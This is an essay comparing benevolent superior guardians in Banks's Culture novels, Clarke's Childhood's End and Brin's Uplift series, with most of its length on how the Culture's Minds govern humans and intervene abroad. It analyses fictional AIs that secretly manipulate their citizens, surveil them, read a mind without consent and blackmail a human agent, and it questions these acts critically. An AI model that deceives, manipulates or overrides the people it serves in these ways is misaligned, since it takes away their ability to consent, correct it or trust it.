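# Benevolent superior guardians in fiction: Banks's Culture, Clarke's Childhood's End and Brin's Uplift

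## Three stories about superior guardians

Science fiction has a long tradition of stories in which beings far more powerful and intelligent than humans arrive and take control, usually with harmful intentions. In a smaller body of fiction, the superior beings mean well, or claim to, and take responsibility for those in their power. Three writers have explored this situation at length. In Iain M. Banks's Culture series (1987 to 2012), superintelligent machines take care of a free and comfortable society. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), courteous aliens rule Earth. In David Brin's Uplift novels (from 1980), older species engineer animals into thinking beings and then require long service of them.

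In all three stories, a *guardian* is a being or group with far greater power and intelligence that takes responsibility for another. The being, species or society in its care is its *charge*. This section reveals how each arrangement ends, because the ending is part of the case for or against it. Readers who want to avoid spoilers may want to read the novels first.

### Who guards whom

Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist who published his science fiction as Iain M. Banks and his other novels as Iain Banks. His Culture series, which comprises nine novels and a few shorter pieces, began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and ended with *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012. The Culture is a galactic society of humanoids and machines with no money, scarcity or formal laws. *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks's background essay, traces it to a federation that seven or eight humanoid species formed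 in space some nine thousand years earlier. Most of its roughly thirty trillion people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across, and others live on ships, the largest of which carry millions. The guardians are the Minds, the superintelligent AIs that run these ships and habitats. The Culture also acts as a guardian abroad. Its Contact section deals with other civilisations, and Contact's covert branch, Special Circumstances, does the work that needs deceit or force.

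Clarke (1917–2008) was an English writer with a degree in physics and mathematics. He published part of *Childhood's End* as a short story, "Guardian Angel", in 1950 and the full novel in 1953, then rewrote its opening in 1990. In the original version, the United States and the Soviet Union are weeks away from launching their first ships to the Moon when giant alien vessels appear over the world's main cities. The aliens, whom humans call the Overlords, take over supervision of international affairs. Their leader on Earth, Karellen, works through the Secretary-General of the United Nations and lets no human see him. When the Overlords finally show themselves after fifty-five years, they look like the devils of Christian folklore, with horns, wings and barbed tails. By then Earth is peaceful and rich. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), a commentary on the novel, notes that crime has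 almost vanished, people who work do so to buy luxuries, and sport takes up nearly a quarter of all human activity.

Then the children develop psychic powers, lose interest in their parents and merge into a single mind. It leaves to join the Overmind, a vast collective intelligence that the Overlords have been serving all along, and consumes the Earth as it goes. No more human children are born. Neither the children's parents nor the Overlords who tutored them can ever follow, as the online SF Encyclopedia's entry *Clarke, Arthur C* points out.

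Brin, born in 1950, is an American writer with a doctorate in physics. His Uplift series began with *Sundiver* (1980), followed by *Startide Rising* (1983), *The Uplift War* (1987) and a second trilogy published from 1995 to 1998. In these books, a thinking species uses breeding and genetic engineering to make an animal species sapient, or capable of reasoning and language. The older species becomes the *patron* and the younger its *client*, which owes a period of service, or *indenture*, that typically lasts 100,000 years. The custom goes back billions of years to a vanished species, the Progenitors. *DAVID BRIN's worlds of UPLIFT* describes humankind as the only species to have reached the stars without a patron. Humans have also uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins on their own initiative. The established species resent this. Humans are therefore guardians themselves, while much older and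 stronger guardians dispute their right to independence.

The three arrangements begin differently. In the Culture, people built thinking machines, those machines designed better ones, and the builders' descendants now live in the care of these later machines. Clarke's Overlords come from outside, uninvited, to a species that already has its own governments and plans. Brin's patrons make their charges into thinking beings, so no neo-dolphin (Brin's name for an uplifted dolphin) existed to have an opinion beforehand. These differences affect what a charge can complain of. A human under the Overlords can point to a life that they interrupted. A neo-chimpanzee has no earlier life as a thinking being, and a citizen of the Culture, born after nine thousand years of the arrangement, would have to argue from a life that nobody around her has led.

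Parts of the problem appear in earlier fiction. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to keep people from harm do so with such zeal that they let people do almost nothing for themselves. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Sirius* (1944) is about a dog given human intelligence who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Uplift*, remains a lonely outsider among unsympathetic people.

### How a story works as a thought experiment

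A thought experiment assumes certain conditions, whether or not they hold in the real world, and reasons about what would follow from them. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. He can now steal without risk of punishment, so if he still has a reason to be honest, that reason cannot be fear. Ruling out fear makes the other explanations of honesty easier to examine.

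Most objections to putting a superior being in charge are objections to cruelty, greed or incompetence. Those objections no longer apply when an author makes the guardian capable and well-meaning, so whatever still seems wrong must have another source. Perhaps the source is dependence itself, secrecy, or the size of the gap between the guardian and those in its care.

Banks is unusually open about which parts he is stipulating. He begins his essay by stating that the Culture "doesn't really exist", and he writes that the stories take artificial intelligence for granted. He argues for other parts of the setting. A ship or habitat far out in space must be nearly self-sufficient, he reasons, so a distant state or company has only a weak hold over it, while the people aboard depend on one another for air and warmth every day. He concludes that a civilisation in space will tend towards "socialism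 within, anarchy without". A reader can accept the starships for the sake of the story and still reject this inference. Whoever controls the air supply of a sealed habitat would seem to have more power over its inhabitants than any mayor has over a town, and Banks's premises do not obviously prevent that person from becoming a tyrant.

Clarke's book draws a consequence from a premise more plainly. The Overlords know far more than humans do, so a human scientist can expect to spend a lifetime finding out what they probably discovered ages ago. Science therefore declines in the novel, although nobody has forbidden it. (The Overlords do forbid some things, including space travel.) The decline depends only on ordinary human motives, which readers can check against their own. The transformation of the children is harder to reason from because Clarke says so little about how it works. In a critical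 essay also titled *Childhood's End*, Samuelson (1973) complains that Clarke explains one impossibility, psychic powers, by another, the Overmind, which readers know only through the Overlords' partial understanding. The decades of peaceful rule before the transformation are a better thought experiment than the ending, even if the ending is what most people remember.

Clarke may have doubted the conclusion. Samuelson notes that Clarke prefaced the paperback with a statement that the opinions in the book were not the author's. He suggests Clarke saw that the choice he had set up, between isolated reason and absorption into something like God, would be hard to defend.

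All three authors assume a gap in power between the guardians and those they guard, but they treat the guardians' goodwill differently. Banks builds it into the Culture's AIs, which other AIs design, within broad limits, to want to live, to want to experience and understand things, and to find existence rewarding. He also thinks it "quite possible" that real AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them, but that is an opinion about the real world, and the novels cannot establish it. For most of *Childhood's End*, Clarke leaves the reader as unsure of Karellen's goodwill as the humans are. In Brin's books, goodwill varies from species to species. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Brin, David*, the patron line nearest to Earth has become corrupt and hopes to feed on human vitality, whereas the humans regard what they have done for dolphins and chimpanzees as a gift.

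A novel also needs a plot, which affects how much of its world readers see. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* calls the Culture "well-conceived as an argument" but adds that lives inside it do not easily make stories. Banks therefore set most of the action in wars and in the Culture's attempts to reform other societies. The hero of his first Culture novel fights for the other side. People who read only the novels see the Culture mostly through its agents and enemies. Banks's essay is often a better guide to the ordinary citizen who never leaves home.

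### Comfort, institutions and intelligence

A guardian can improve its charge's condition in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse. It can make the charge more comfortable, as a landlord does by putting central heating into a cold flat. The tenant is warmer and healthier, but she is no cleverer and has no more say over the building. It can improve the charge's institutions, meaning the rules and bodies through which people deal with one another. Traffic lights at a dangerous crossroads, for example, reduce crashes without changing the drivers or their tempers. Or it can raise the charge's intelligence. The nearest everyday case is probably iodine in table salt, which protects children's developing brains from a deficiency that would slow their learning. The iodine changes what a child will be able to think, and so what she will later be able to want and object to.

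The word *uplift* is used in two senses. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines it as making a sentient species from a non-sentient one, and gives *Sundiver* as its earliest quotation. Critics also use it for an advanced society bringing a less advanced one up to its own technological level, as Contact tries to do in Banks's novels. That changes people's comfort and institutions, but it need not make them more intelligent. The narrower sense, deliberately raising another being's intelligence, is more useful because the moral problems differ. A society can consider a new constitution and reject it, but a chimpanzee can't reject a proposal to make it sapient, because it would have to be sapient already to understand the proposal.

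The guardians in the three bodies of work differ fairly clearly in what they provide. The Minds of Banks's Culture provide nearly unlimited comfort and institutions so light that the Culture can do without laws, but only a modest rise in intelligence. The Overlords of Childhood's End bring comfort and world peace. They leave adult minds as they found them, but the children eventually change into something that "more intelligent" hardly describes. The patrons in Brin's Uplift books raise their clients' intelligence above all, and may leave them neither comfortable nor free.

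### Four questions for any guardian

Four questions bring out most of what matters in these arrangements, and they apply equally well to a Mind, an Overlord and a patron species:

- Does the guardian raise the charge's abilities, and how far?
- Whose purposes does the guardian serve?
- Can the charge refuse or leave?
- Does the charge know what the guardian is doing?

A parent and a pet owner may both be devoted, but they differ on the question about abilities. The parent is working towards *parity*, the state in which the charge has become roughly as capable as the guardian, and the pet owner is not. Brin's clients can reach parity, since they may become patrons themselves after their indenture. Banks writes that people in the Culture are born with "significantly (though not immensely)" greater intelligence than they would naturally inherit, which still leaves them far below the Minds throughout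 their long lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, is referring to this gap when he argues that even kind Minds take away something that humans should have kept.

It is hard to judge a guardian's purposes from its good manners. An estate agent can be friendly, honest and helpful to a buyer while working for the seller. In a line that Stanford Law School quotes, Karellen asks people to remember that he is "only a civil servant" carrying out a colonial policy he did not make, and they have no way to find out who made it. Brin's patrons have a more open interest, since their clients must serve them in return for uplift. This exchange isn't necessarily fair, but both sides know about it.

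Refusing a guardian and leaving one are separate freedoms, and people under a guardian's care may have only one of them. Someone born in the Culture never agreed to it, but she can live elsewhere. If she leaves, she loses the Culture's technology, and Contact monitors where she settles. Clarke's humans have neither freedom in any meaningful form. They did not invite the Overlords, and Karellen tells them that the stars are not for man, so they have nowhere to go.

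Knowledge affects how much all the other answers count. Samuelson shows that the Overlords change their story more than once, after first claiming that they came to stop humanity from destroying itself. If a large majority had freely voted to keep them on those terms, the vote would probably not count as consent to a different purpose, just as a patient who signs a consent form for one operation has not agreed to another, however skilled the surgeon.

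## How the Minds of the Culture look after humans

The fullest account of how the Culture runs itself is an essay by Banks, which his friend, the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod, posted on Usenet for him on 10 August 1994. Six of the nine Culture novels came later. In the essay, people govern themselves while machines do the work. The novels, especially *Excession* (1996), show the Minds also arranging a great deal in private.

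### What the Minds run and what people decide

An Orbital's controlling AI, often a Mind, occupies the Hub, a station at the centre of the ring. It runs, or helps to run, the transport, manufacturing and maintenance systems, and acts as telephone exchange, library and traffic control. A ship's Mind is even more closely involved, because it is to the ship what a human brain is to the body. The largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, carry all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can. Banks compares each one's abilities to those of a large state, or arguably a whole planet. Computers too simple to be conscious do the factory work, and anyone who supervises them does it for enjoyment.

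Citizens of the Culture decide things by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. If a matter concerns only part of a habitat, any human or machine who can reasonably claim a stake in it may vote. A Hub or similar machine then usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans help on a rota, but mainly as liaison officers with little executive power. Banks says one of the few rules the Culture applies strictly is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

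Voting is more limited on a ship, because the ship is the Mind's body and the Mind can hardly let a committee control it. Passengers may suggest a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland on board, and even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

Before the war with the Idirans, a religious and expansionist species, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction, keeping its territory, which few real states would allow. Many of its members never came back, and millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals remain separate from the main Culture.

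The rules give a Mind and a human equal votes, but the Hub's other jobs make them unequal everywhere else. The Hub is like a town official who runs the telephone exchange, the library and the power station, and also carries out every decision the residents make. Even if she is perfectly honest, the residents will learn about most problems, and usually the possible solutions, from her.

### Crime without prisons

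The Culture has no laws and enforces good behaviour mostly through manners. People stop talking to an offender, leave him off the guest list or publish sarcastic anonymous stories about him. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns him a *slap-drone*, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Milder versions exist for people who are violent but have not killed. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the champion game-player Gurgeh explains the system to a foreigner and adds that someone with a slap-drone gets few party invitations, which he calls "social death".

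A slap-drone is gentler than a prison in most ways. The murderer keeps his home, his comforts and any friends who will still see him, and loses only the ability to kill. But the drone guards him for life, and Banks mentions no parole. The Culture can be this lenient because its machines are so much more capable than its people. A society of equals has to lock up dangerous people partly because it cannot give each of them a guard who never sleeps or loses a fight.

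If a parent maltreats a child, which includes denying the child an education, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with help from the local Mind and after a small-scale vote. Machines with serious personality problems must choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role and supervised exile.

### "Passengers, pets and parasites"

In his best-known remark about the status of humans, Banks writes that humans and drones, the Culture's smaller AIs, rank aboard starships "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Neither is needed to run a ship. Since these drones are about as intelligent as humans and rank alongside them, the low status comes from the gap in ability between both groups and the Minds, and has little to do with being biological.

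The Culture's machines think much faster than humans. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, collects examples from *Excession*. A drone can run a full check of its systems, scan its surroundings and think through its situation at length in less than two seconds. A month feels to it like a series of life sentences. Minds are faster still, and they spend much of their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws.

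Banks explains why the Minds bother with humans at all in *Look to Windward* (2000), and Fetlińska summarises his explanation. AIs normally inherit something of the character of the civilisation that builds them. Some civilisations tried to build AIs without it, and these "perfect AIs" left the material universe almost immediately. On this account, the Culture's Minds stay because they inherited some of their makers' character. One Mind in *Excession* describes getting to know its passengers as a duty that grew into fascination, and it gossips with other ships about how people's careers and love affairs turned out. Some Minds say they would die to protect the humans in their care.

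The Minds' affection for humans seems sincere, which makes the Minds more than efficient caretakers. But the humans could still be pets, since people love their pets too.

### How far people are raised

The Culture improves the human body much more than the human intellect. Banks mentions thousands of alterations besides the modest rise in inborn intelligence. Culture humans have better immune systems and sharper senses, can switch off pain, and recover fully from wounds that would kill or maim anyone else. They can change sex over about a year by willing it. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, and for about three hundred of those they age very slowly from a physical state like that of someone in their mid-twenties.

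Most people also have drug glands in their central nervous systems, which release mood-altering or sense-altering chemicals on command, with no hangover or addiction. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, highlights Sharp Blue, one of up to three hundred drugs available to Gurgeh, which he uses to make complicated things seem simple. Nearly everyone can get this mild boost to the intellect at any time, for free, but it is among the least popular of the drugs because it gives no direct pleasure and takes real concentration to produce.

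Many people in the later novels also have a neural lace, a mesh that grows through the brain and gives them perfect recall, access to databases and a way to save their memories. Even with these enhancements, they are far less capable than a Mind. Fetlińska attributes the gap to the slowness of neurons and the limit a skull places on brain size, whereas a Mind can occupy a ship or an asteroid. This explains why a biological brain can't catch up, but not why people stay in biological brains when the Culture can already copy a personality into a machine.

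### The ways out

Nobody in the Culture has to live the standard life or die the standard death. Banks lists several alternatives in his essay, and a passage from *Excession* that Leach quotes adds a few more. A Culture citizen may:

- become biologically immortal;
- have her personality transcribed into an AI, then die believing that she continues there;
- go into *Storage*, a kind of suspended animation, and wake after a set time or when something interesting happens;
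- join a group mind;
- accept an open invitation from one of the galaxy's Elder civilisations, without really knowing what it involves;
- leave the Culture for another society.

People use these exits. According to BingeBooks' listing for *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the oldest person in the Culture is over nine thousand years old. In *Excession*, one ship keeps enough people in Storage to pose them, with their permission, in life-size recreations of famous paintings and battles.

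Most of the alternatives to an ordinary Culture life keep a person alive longer or take her elsewhere, and only a few could make her much more intelligent. Immortality gives her more time with the same brain, and Storage lets her wake at a later date. Transcription looks more promising, since a personality running on a machine isn't limited by a skull and could presumably expand. An invitation from an Elder civilisation might lead somewhere higher still, though nobody inside the Culture can say where. Banks therefore seems to leave open at least two routes towards parity with the Minds. But most people in the Culture live for about four centuries, at roughly the same level of intelligence, and then die.

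### Why so few people try to rise

Banks's first explanation is fashion. The Culture has passed through long periods when people merged with machines or altered their bodies drastically, and some groups descended from them survive. The stories happen to take place between about 1300 and 2100 AD, when people have returned, "probably temporarily", to something more traditional. This is partly plausible, since taste in bodies could well shift over centuries in a society where people live for four hundred years. But fashions normally change in both directions, and in nine thousand years none seems to have led most of the population to raise themselves to the level of the Minds.

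His other explanation is philosophical. Culture people regard death as part of life and as something that gives a life its shape, and they consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. Norman, in *THE CULTURE OF 'THE CULTURE'*, a doctoral thesis on the series, similarly argues that citizens modify themselves to improve their humanity and have little wish to transcend it. Many thoughtful people in the real world hold similar views, so the explanation is not suspicious in itself. The mention of manners is more worrying, because manners are the main means of enforcement in a society without laws, and people may be less willing to socialise with someone who refuses to die at the usual age.

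Banks suggests a way to test such preferences, although he applies it to other subjects. He treats people's free choices as a measure of how good their lives are. If people can easily change sex, he argues, a society that treats one sex badly will soon see its members switching to the other. If they can drug themselves whenever they like, widespread stupor will show that something is wrong with ordinary life. By the same reasoning, if people could become far more intelligent and few bother, human life in the Culture must be satisfying enough.

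A Culture citizen's contentment is good evidence that the Minds look after her well only if they haven't shaped what she wants. But the Minds, or AIs like them, have a hand in nearly everything that forms her wishes, including her education, her surroundings, her language and possibly her genes. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), Alan Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis, describes Marain as a synthetic language that Minds invented to shape the thinking of its speakers. When Gurgeh spends months speaking the language of a crueller society, a drone notices his personality changing, and he begins to play like a citizen of the Culture only after speaking Marain again. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a desire that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances, as when a prisoner stops wanting to go outside. The suspicion is that in the Culture, the Minds adjust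 people's desires for them.

Some evidence counts against this. Not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain, and some people refuse the standard genetic changes. In "The State of the Art" (1989), the Culture agent Linter decides to stay on Earth in the 1970s and live as an ordinary human, without his drug glands. The ship responsible for him, the *Arbitrary*, thinks this is a mistake but helps him anyway. A Mind that cared mainly about keeping people content and compliant would probably have talked him out of it. However, the ship says it agreed once it "couldn't reasonably decide he was mad", so his freedom still depended on a Mind's opinion of his sanity. Linter also wanted to become less than a Culture human, so his case doesn't show what the ship would have done for someone who wanted to become its equal.

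One would expect the Culture's people to be contented whether the Minds were respecting their wishes or skilfully managing them. The inhabitants cannot easily tell which is happening, and readers are not much better placed to tell.

### Subliming

In the later novels, a whole civilisation can *Sublime*, which means that its people and AIs leave the material universe together for a higher form of existence that those left behind can barely understand. A single Mind can also Sublime alone, but an ordinary human generally has to wait until her whole society wants to, so this is a poor option for a dissatisfied individual. If a society does choose to Sublime, though, it could end the guardians' superiority by moving everyone out of the world in which that superiority mattered.

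Most civilisations as advanced as the Culture eventually Sublime, or leave the material universe. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) proposes that the Culture's humans ought to grow into Minds over time. In the comments under the essay, Ramarren replied that such growth is common in Banks's galaxy, and argued that the Culture is an exception because people who disagree with its way of life Sublime before they can influence anyone.

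This is a good explanation of why so few people try to rise. If you ask the residents of a remote village whether they would like to live in a city, most will say no, because those who wanted to have already moved. The explanation would be stronger if individuals in the Culture could Sublime as easily as villagers can move to a city, but joining another civilisation that is about to Sublime might serve the same purpose.

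Yudkowsky rejected the premise, writing that Banks had added Subliming later and that it made nonsense of the earlier books. If greater intelligence was so easy to get, he asked, why didn't the Culture or the Idirans use it to win their war? He refused to count *Excession* as part of the series. Another commenter, luzr, pointed to the Dra'Azon in *Consider Phlebas*, an immensely powerful species that keeps both armies away from the planet where much of the novel takes place. Yudkowsky had just reread the book and replied that it never uses the word "Sublimed". In his view, it presents the Dra'Azon simply as much older and shows the Culture improving its technology as fast as it can. The plot centers on a lost Mind that can do things the Culture had thought impossible.

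He has a fair case about the first novel, but the idea is older than *Excession*. Banks's 1994 essay mentions countless civilisations that have "disappeared from the normal universe altogether to cultivate lives even less comprehensible". A commenter named conscious bob defended Banks on different grounds, arguing that authors are entitled to refine a work in progress, and noted that the "perfect AIs" of *Look to Windward* show Banks thinking through the consequences.

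Subliming partly resolves the puzzle about the war. As someone else in the thread observed, those who Sublime lose interest in the material universe, so Subliming is no more a way to win a war than having the entire population emigrate. But if intelligence can rise so far that its owner departs, it should also be able to rise a little less far, and a slightly cleverer Mind that stayed behind would have been very useful against the Idirans. Subliming doesn't explain why the intelligence of those who remain appears to have stopped growing at a level that suits the plot.

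### The Gzilt: a people without Minds in charge

The Gzilt in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) are close to a control group for the Culture. They helped to set it up about ten thousand years before the story begins but decided not to join, as Glenn (2022) recounts in *HADRON AGE SF (45)*. Fantasy Literature's *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks* puts their technology roughly level with the Culture's. Uploaded people crew their warships, where the Culture would use a Mind. The Gzilt have now decided collectively to Sublime.

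The example of the Gzilt suggests that the Culture's arrangement was a choice. The Gzilt had similar technology but kept their most powerful machines in the hands of their own members, and their society survived for just as long. Their uploaded officers are evidently close enough to Minds in ability for the Gzilt to manage without them, though they may not be their equals.

The Gzilt are not a very encouraging example of self-rule, however. *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks* (2015), a review on the blog Wrong Questions, describes how the politician Banstegeyn goes to increasingly immoral lengths to keep the Subliming on schedule, and how much he enjoys his power. His forces attack Vyr Cossont, a musician trying to check a troubling claim about her people's past, and a Culture ship rescues her. The Gzilt had stayed out of the Culture partly because their holy book had correctly predicted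 many inventions, which convinced them that they were special. The politics blog Duck of Minerva describes the novel's puzzle as whether to tell a people about to Sublime that their civilisation may rest on a lie.

The Gzilt command their own warships, but they may be making the largest decision in their history on false information. One of their own leaders works harder than anyone to keep the truth from them.

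### Are the humans pets?

The case for calling the Culture a dystopia begins with surveillance. Nearly everyone carries a *terminal*, a small device that connects its owner to the local AI and can summon almost any help. The Culture has true stories of people who fell off cliffs, screamed into their terminals and lived because the Hub sent a drone to catch them. Gurgeh remarks that terminals also make crime very hard to hide. Leach notices that Culture stories in which things go wrong traditionally begin with someone losing a terminal or leaving it at home. She compares them to fairy tales about children who stray from the path, and sees the relationship between AIs and humans as that of parent and child.

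The Minds also manipulate people. In *Excession*, a group of them secretly provokes the Affront, a cruel alien species, into aggression that will give the Culture an excuse for war. The Culture's citizens voted on the Idiran War, but they can't vote on this plot because they haven't heard of it. In the same novel, a well-meaning ship called the *Sleeper Service* arranges two people's lives around its own guilt. It feels responsible for the break-up of two lovers, and it agrees to help in the crisis only if the man comes aboard to meet the woman again. She says that she doesn't want to see him. Fetlińska quotes the reply of the ship's human-shaped representative, which protests that it brought him all this way just for her.

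Even privacy of thought depends on the Minds' good manners. Reading someone's mind without permission is the worst breach of etiquette in the Culture, but one ship, the *Grey Area*, does it anyway. The other Minds despise the ship, exclude it and give it an obscene nickname, but they don't consider the matter urgent enough to take away its ability to read minds.

A sceptic can also point out that the humans cause little trouble. They can have almost anything they ask for, yet by convention each has one child, and hardly anyone raises a private army or an enormous family. Jacobs finds, relatedly, that the Minds easily manage billions of people at home but repeatedly misjudge foreign societies. He infers that their power is mainly "the power of control", which works on people who speak their language and use their drugs.

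Taken together, these details are disturbing, because the humans' position is much like that of a well-treated dog. The Minds designed the society, chose its language, watch its members and conceal their most important plans. They give the humans affection, excellent medical care and plenty of stimulation, but when something serious happens, they deal with it among themselves.

Parts of the picture are weaker than they look. A simpler explanation for Jacobs's pattern is that the Minds know far more about their own citizens than about foreigners, and that comfortable people with little to fight over are easy to predict. The lack of private armies may show only that most people don't want one. Jacobs himself says that citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening and that the Minds seem to comply, at least for a while. Unlike dogs, whose owners decide whether they breed, where they live and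 when to end their lives, Culture humans make all these decisions for themselves. They can also refuse treatment, turn down enhancements or move abroad.

The right to leave is the strongest reply to the charge that the Minds hold humans captive. The Peace faction left in enormous numbers, taking its habitats with it, and nobody pursued it. But the right to leave is a weaker reply to the charge that the Minds manipulate humans, since a guardian that can shape what people want doesn't need to stop them from leaving.

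Defenders also argue that humans need protection from one another. A commenter under *Amputation of Destiny* says that ambitious people have brought down every human civilisation so far, and that only something like the Minds could stop them from doing it again. This also answers the previous section's worry about who controls the air supply of a sealed habitat. Somebody has to, and a Mind with no wish to be a tyrant is a safer choice than someone like Banstegeyn. Banks told the researcher Jude Roberts in a 2010 interview that he hoped humans might one day invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are" (quoted by Kattullus in *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, on the website MetaFilter).

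The argument depends heavily on the Minds being "decent". Banks can guarantee this by writing them that way, and in the novels they mostly deserve people's trust. If they stopped deserving it, the humans could do very little. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence *domination*. On his account, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her life at will, even if that someone is kind and never does. The Culture's humans are in this position with the Minds, and their referendums and comfortable lives don't change that.

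Protection from tyrants is a good reason to have Minds, but it does not explain why hardly any of them used to be human. Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for almost all of its history, although the Culture can copy a person into a machine. If many Minds had once been human, humans would have guardians who remembered being human, and an ambitious child on an Orbital could hope to become a Mind.

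## How the Culture intervenes in less advanced societies

The Culture tries to improve the institutions of a whole civilisation: who rules, what rulers may do to everyone else, and how they lose power. Unlike the Culture's own citizens, the people it decides to help usually can't vote against a plan they dislike or move abroad, and some never learn that anyone is helping them.

### From discovery to intervention

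The Culture intervenes in less advanced societies through Contact, which discovers, catalogues, investigates and evaluates other civilisations and interacts with them, in Banks's words, "if thought prudent". Most citizens rarely meet a Contact ship. Banks calls Contact almost a civilisation within a civilisation, and no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful country.

A Contact ship finds an inhabited planet and studies it, often in secret. The Minds estimate how the society would develop with and without their intervention, then intervene openly, covertly or not at all. According to *A Political History of the Future* (2018), Special Circumstances sometimes nudges societies towards fairer government and sometimes organises coups and civil wars, hoping for better results later. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks Culture Novels* (2017) lists among Contact's options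 studying a planet but leaving it untouched, and intervening at a crucial moment in a society's history.

Some of the Culture's covert work is mild. In *Inversions* (1998), a foreign doctor at a royal court tries to influence the king and his advisers for the better, and Banks hints that she works for Special Circumstances. A bodyguard in another land protects his master but does not try to reform anything. Sci Phi Journal calls the doctor's view a "Theory of Beneficial Intervention", the belief that a more advanced civilisation can and should improve a less advanced one.

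Other work is violent, and the Culture often hires outsiders to do it. In the interview published by Roberts (2014), Banks says he invented the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, the mercenary hero of *Use of Weapons* (1990). He wanted a brilliant soldier to be on the right side, so he needed a good society that would use him for "dirty but justified work".

The Culture has no need of anyone else's land, labour or minerals. Binder (2020), in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth*, argues that this lets Banks examine liberal intervention without the usual suspicion of greed. But intervening does benefit the Culture's own humans. Banks writes that they would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, and that Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". He also told Roberts that the Culture has put off Subliming to stay and improve the physical universe, because he thinks leaving would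 be selfish.

### What Banks claims for Contact

Banks told Roberts that the Culture had to be able to "prove", not just claim, that it was "generally doing the right thing" when it intervened uninvited, and that the proof always had "something to do with statistics". The word "generally" allows for failures, so a good record could still include some disasters.

To prove that intervention helps, the Culture would have to compare the societies it changed with similar ones that it left alone, over a long enough period for the effects to appear. A society that abolishes slavery after Contact arrives might have been about to abolish it anyway, just as most people who take a remedy for a cold would have recovered without it.

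In his essay on the Culture, Banks writes that Contact tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential as a whole, without draining away their best people or turning them into miniature versions of the Culture. For the same reason, the Culture does not generally encourage immigration, which it sees as too much like disguised colonialism. Whole civilisations occasionally join, if there is a particularly good reason and Contact thinks the neighbours won't object.

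### The Empire of Azad

In *The Player of Games*, the Culture intervenes in the Empire of Azad through one man. The empire shares its name with a very complex strategy game, and how well people play it determines their place in society. Its people have three sexes, and Binder notes that one ruthlessly exploits the other two.

Gurgeh, the champion game-player, is bored at home. A drone tempts him into cheating against a young opponent, then blackmails him with the evidence until he accepts Contact's invitation to compete in Azad. The end of the novel reveals that the same drone, in disguise, went with him as an agent of Special Circumstances.

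During the tournament, the drone shows Gurgeh the empire's broadcasts of sex and torture. According to *Utopias Module Week 12* (2008), a set of university course notes, this is when he stops seeing the empire as a game and sees it as a real evil. He goes on to beat the Emperor, and the social order collapses. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), explains that playing the game holds the empire together. The game is supposed to pick the people fittest to rule, so when the Emperor loses to a foreigner, either he has no claim to the throne or the game doesn't measure fitness and neither he nor his officials ever had a claim to power.

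In The Player of Games, the Culture brings down a vicious government by sending one player and no army, which makes the intervention look ideal. But Jacobs argues in The New Atlantis that the Minds of Special Circumstances seem to know from the start that they don't fully understand Azad's politics. They removed what held the empire together without being sure how it would collapse. The result is good only if something less cruel replaces the empire, and readers see little of what its subjects got instead because Banks then follows Gurgeh home.

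Gurgeh can also complain that the Culture blackmailed him when it could have told him why it needed his talent. The blackmail suggests that Special Circumstances will treat a citizen much as it treats a foreigner when the stakes are high enough.

### Earth in 1977

In "The State of the Art", the crew of the *Arbitrary* study Earth in 1977 and disagree about what to do. Diziet Sma, who also appears in *Use of Weapons* as Zakalwe's handler, wants the Culture to intervene and fix the problems humans have created. Her colleague Li wants to destroy the planet with a tiny black hole. Contact decides to leave Earth alone to see how it develops without the Culture.

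Earth therefore serves as something like a control group, the patients in a medical trial who do not receive the new treatment. The Culture needs such planets for its statistics. But doctors normally ask patients for consent before a trial, and they stop withholding a treatment once they have good evidence that it works. If the Culture can already prove that intervention helps, it is hard to see why billions of humans should go on suffering wars and diseases that it could end. Its proof is less complete than Banks suggests if it still needs Earth for comparison.

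Contact could reply that evidence about societies in general does not settle what would happen on Earth. In 1977 Earth had two nuclear-armed alliances, each likely to suspect the other of causing any sudden change, so even a guardian with a good record elsewhere might doubt that it could improve matters. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it applies equally to the planets where Contact does intervene.

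### The Chelgrian civil war

The background to *Look to Windward* is the Culture's intervention among the Chelgrians, who evolved from fierce predators and lived under an exceptionally strict caste system. Contact observed them in secret, and its Minds decided that the castes made further development almost impossible. As Jacobs recounts in *The New Atlantis*, Contact then covertly created a movement to rebuild the society on more equal lines. This led to a civil war that killed billions of Chelgrians. The Culture later admitted what it had done.

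Most people would consider the Minds' aim decent, since they wanted to end the Chelgrians' rigid caste system and sought nothing for the Culture itself. Yet their intervention killed as many people as the caste system might have killed over centuries, and perhaps more than it ever would have. Banks never explains why the Minds failed to foresee this.

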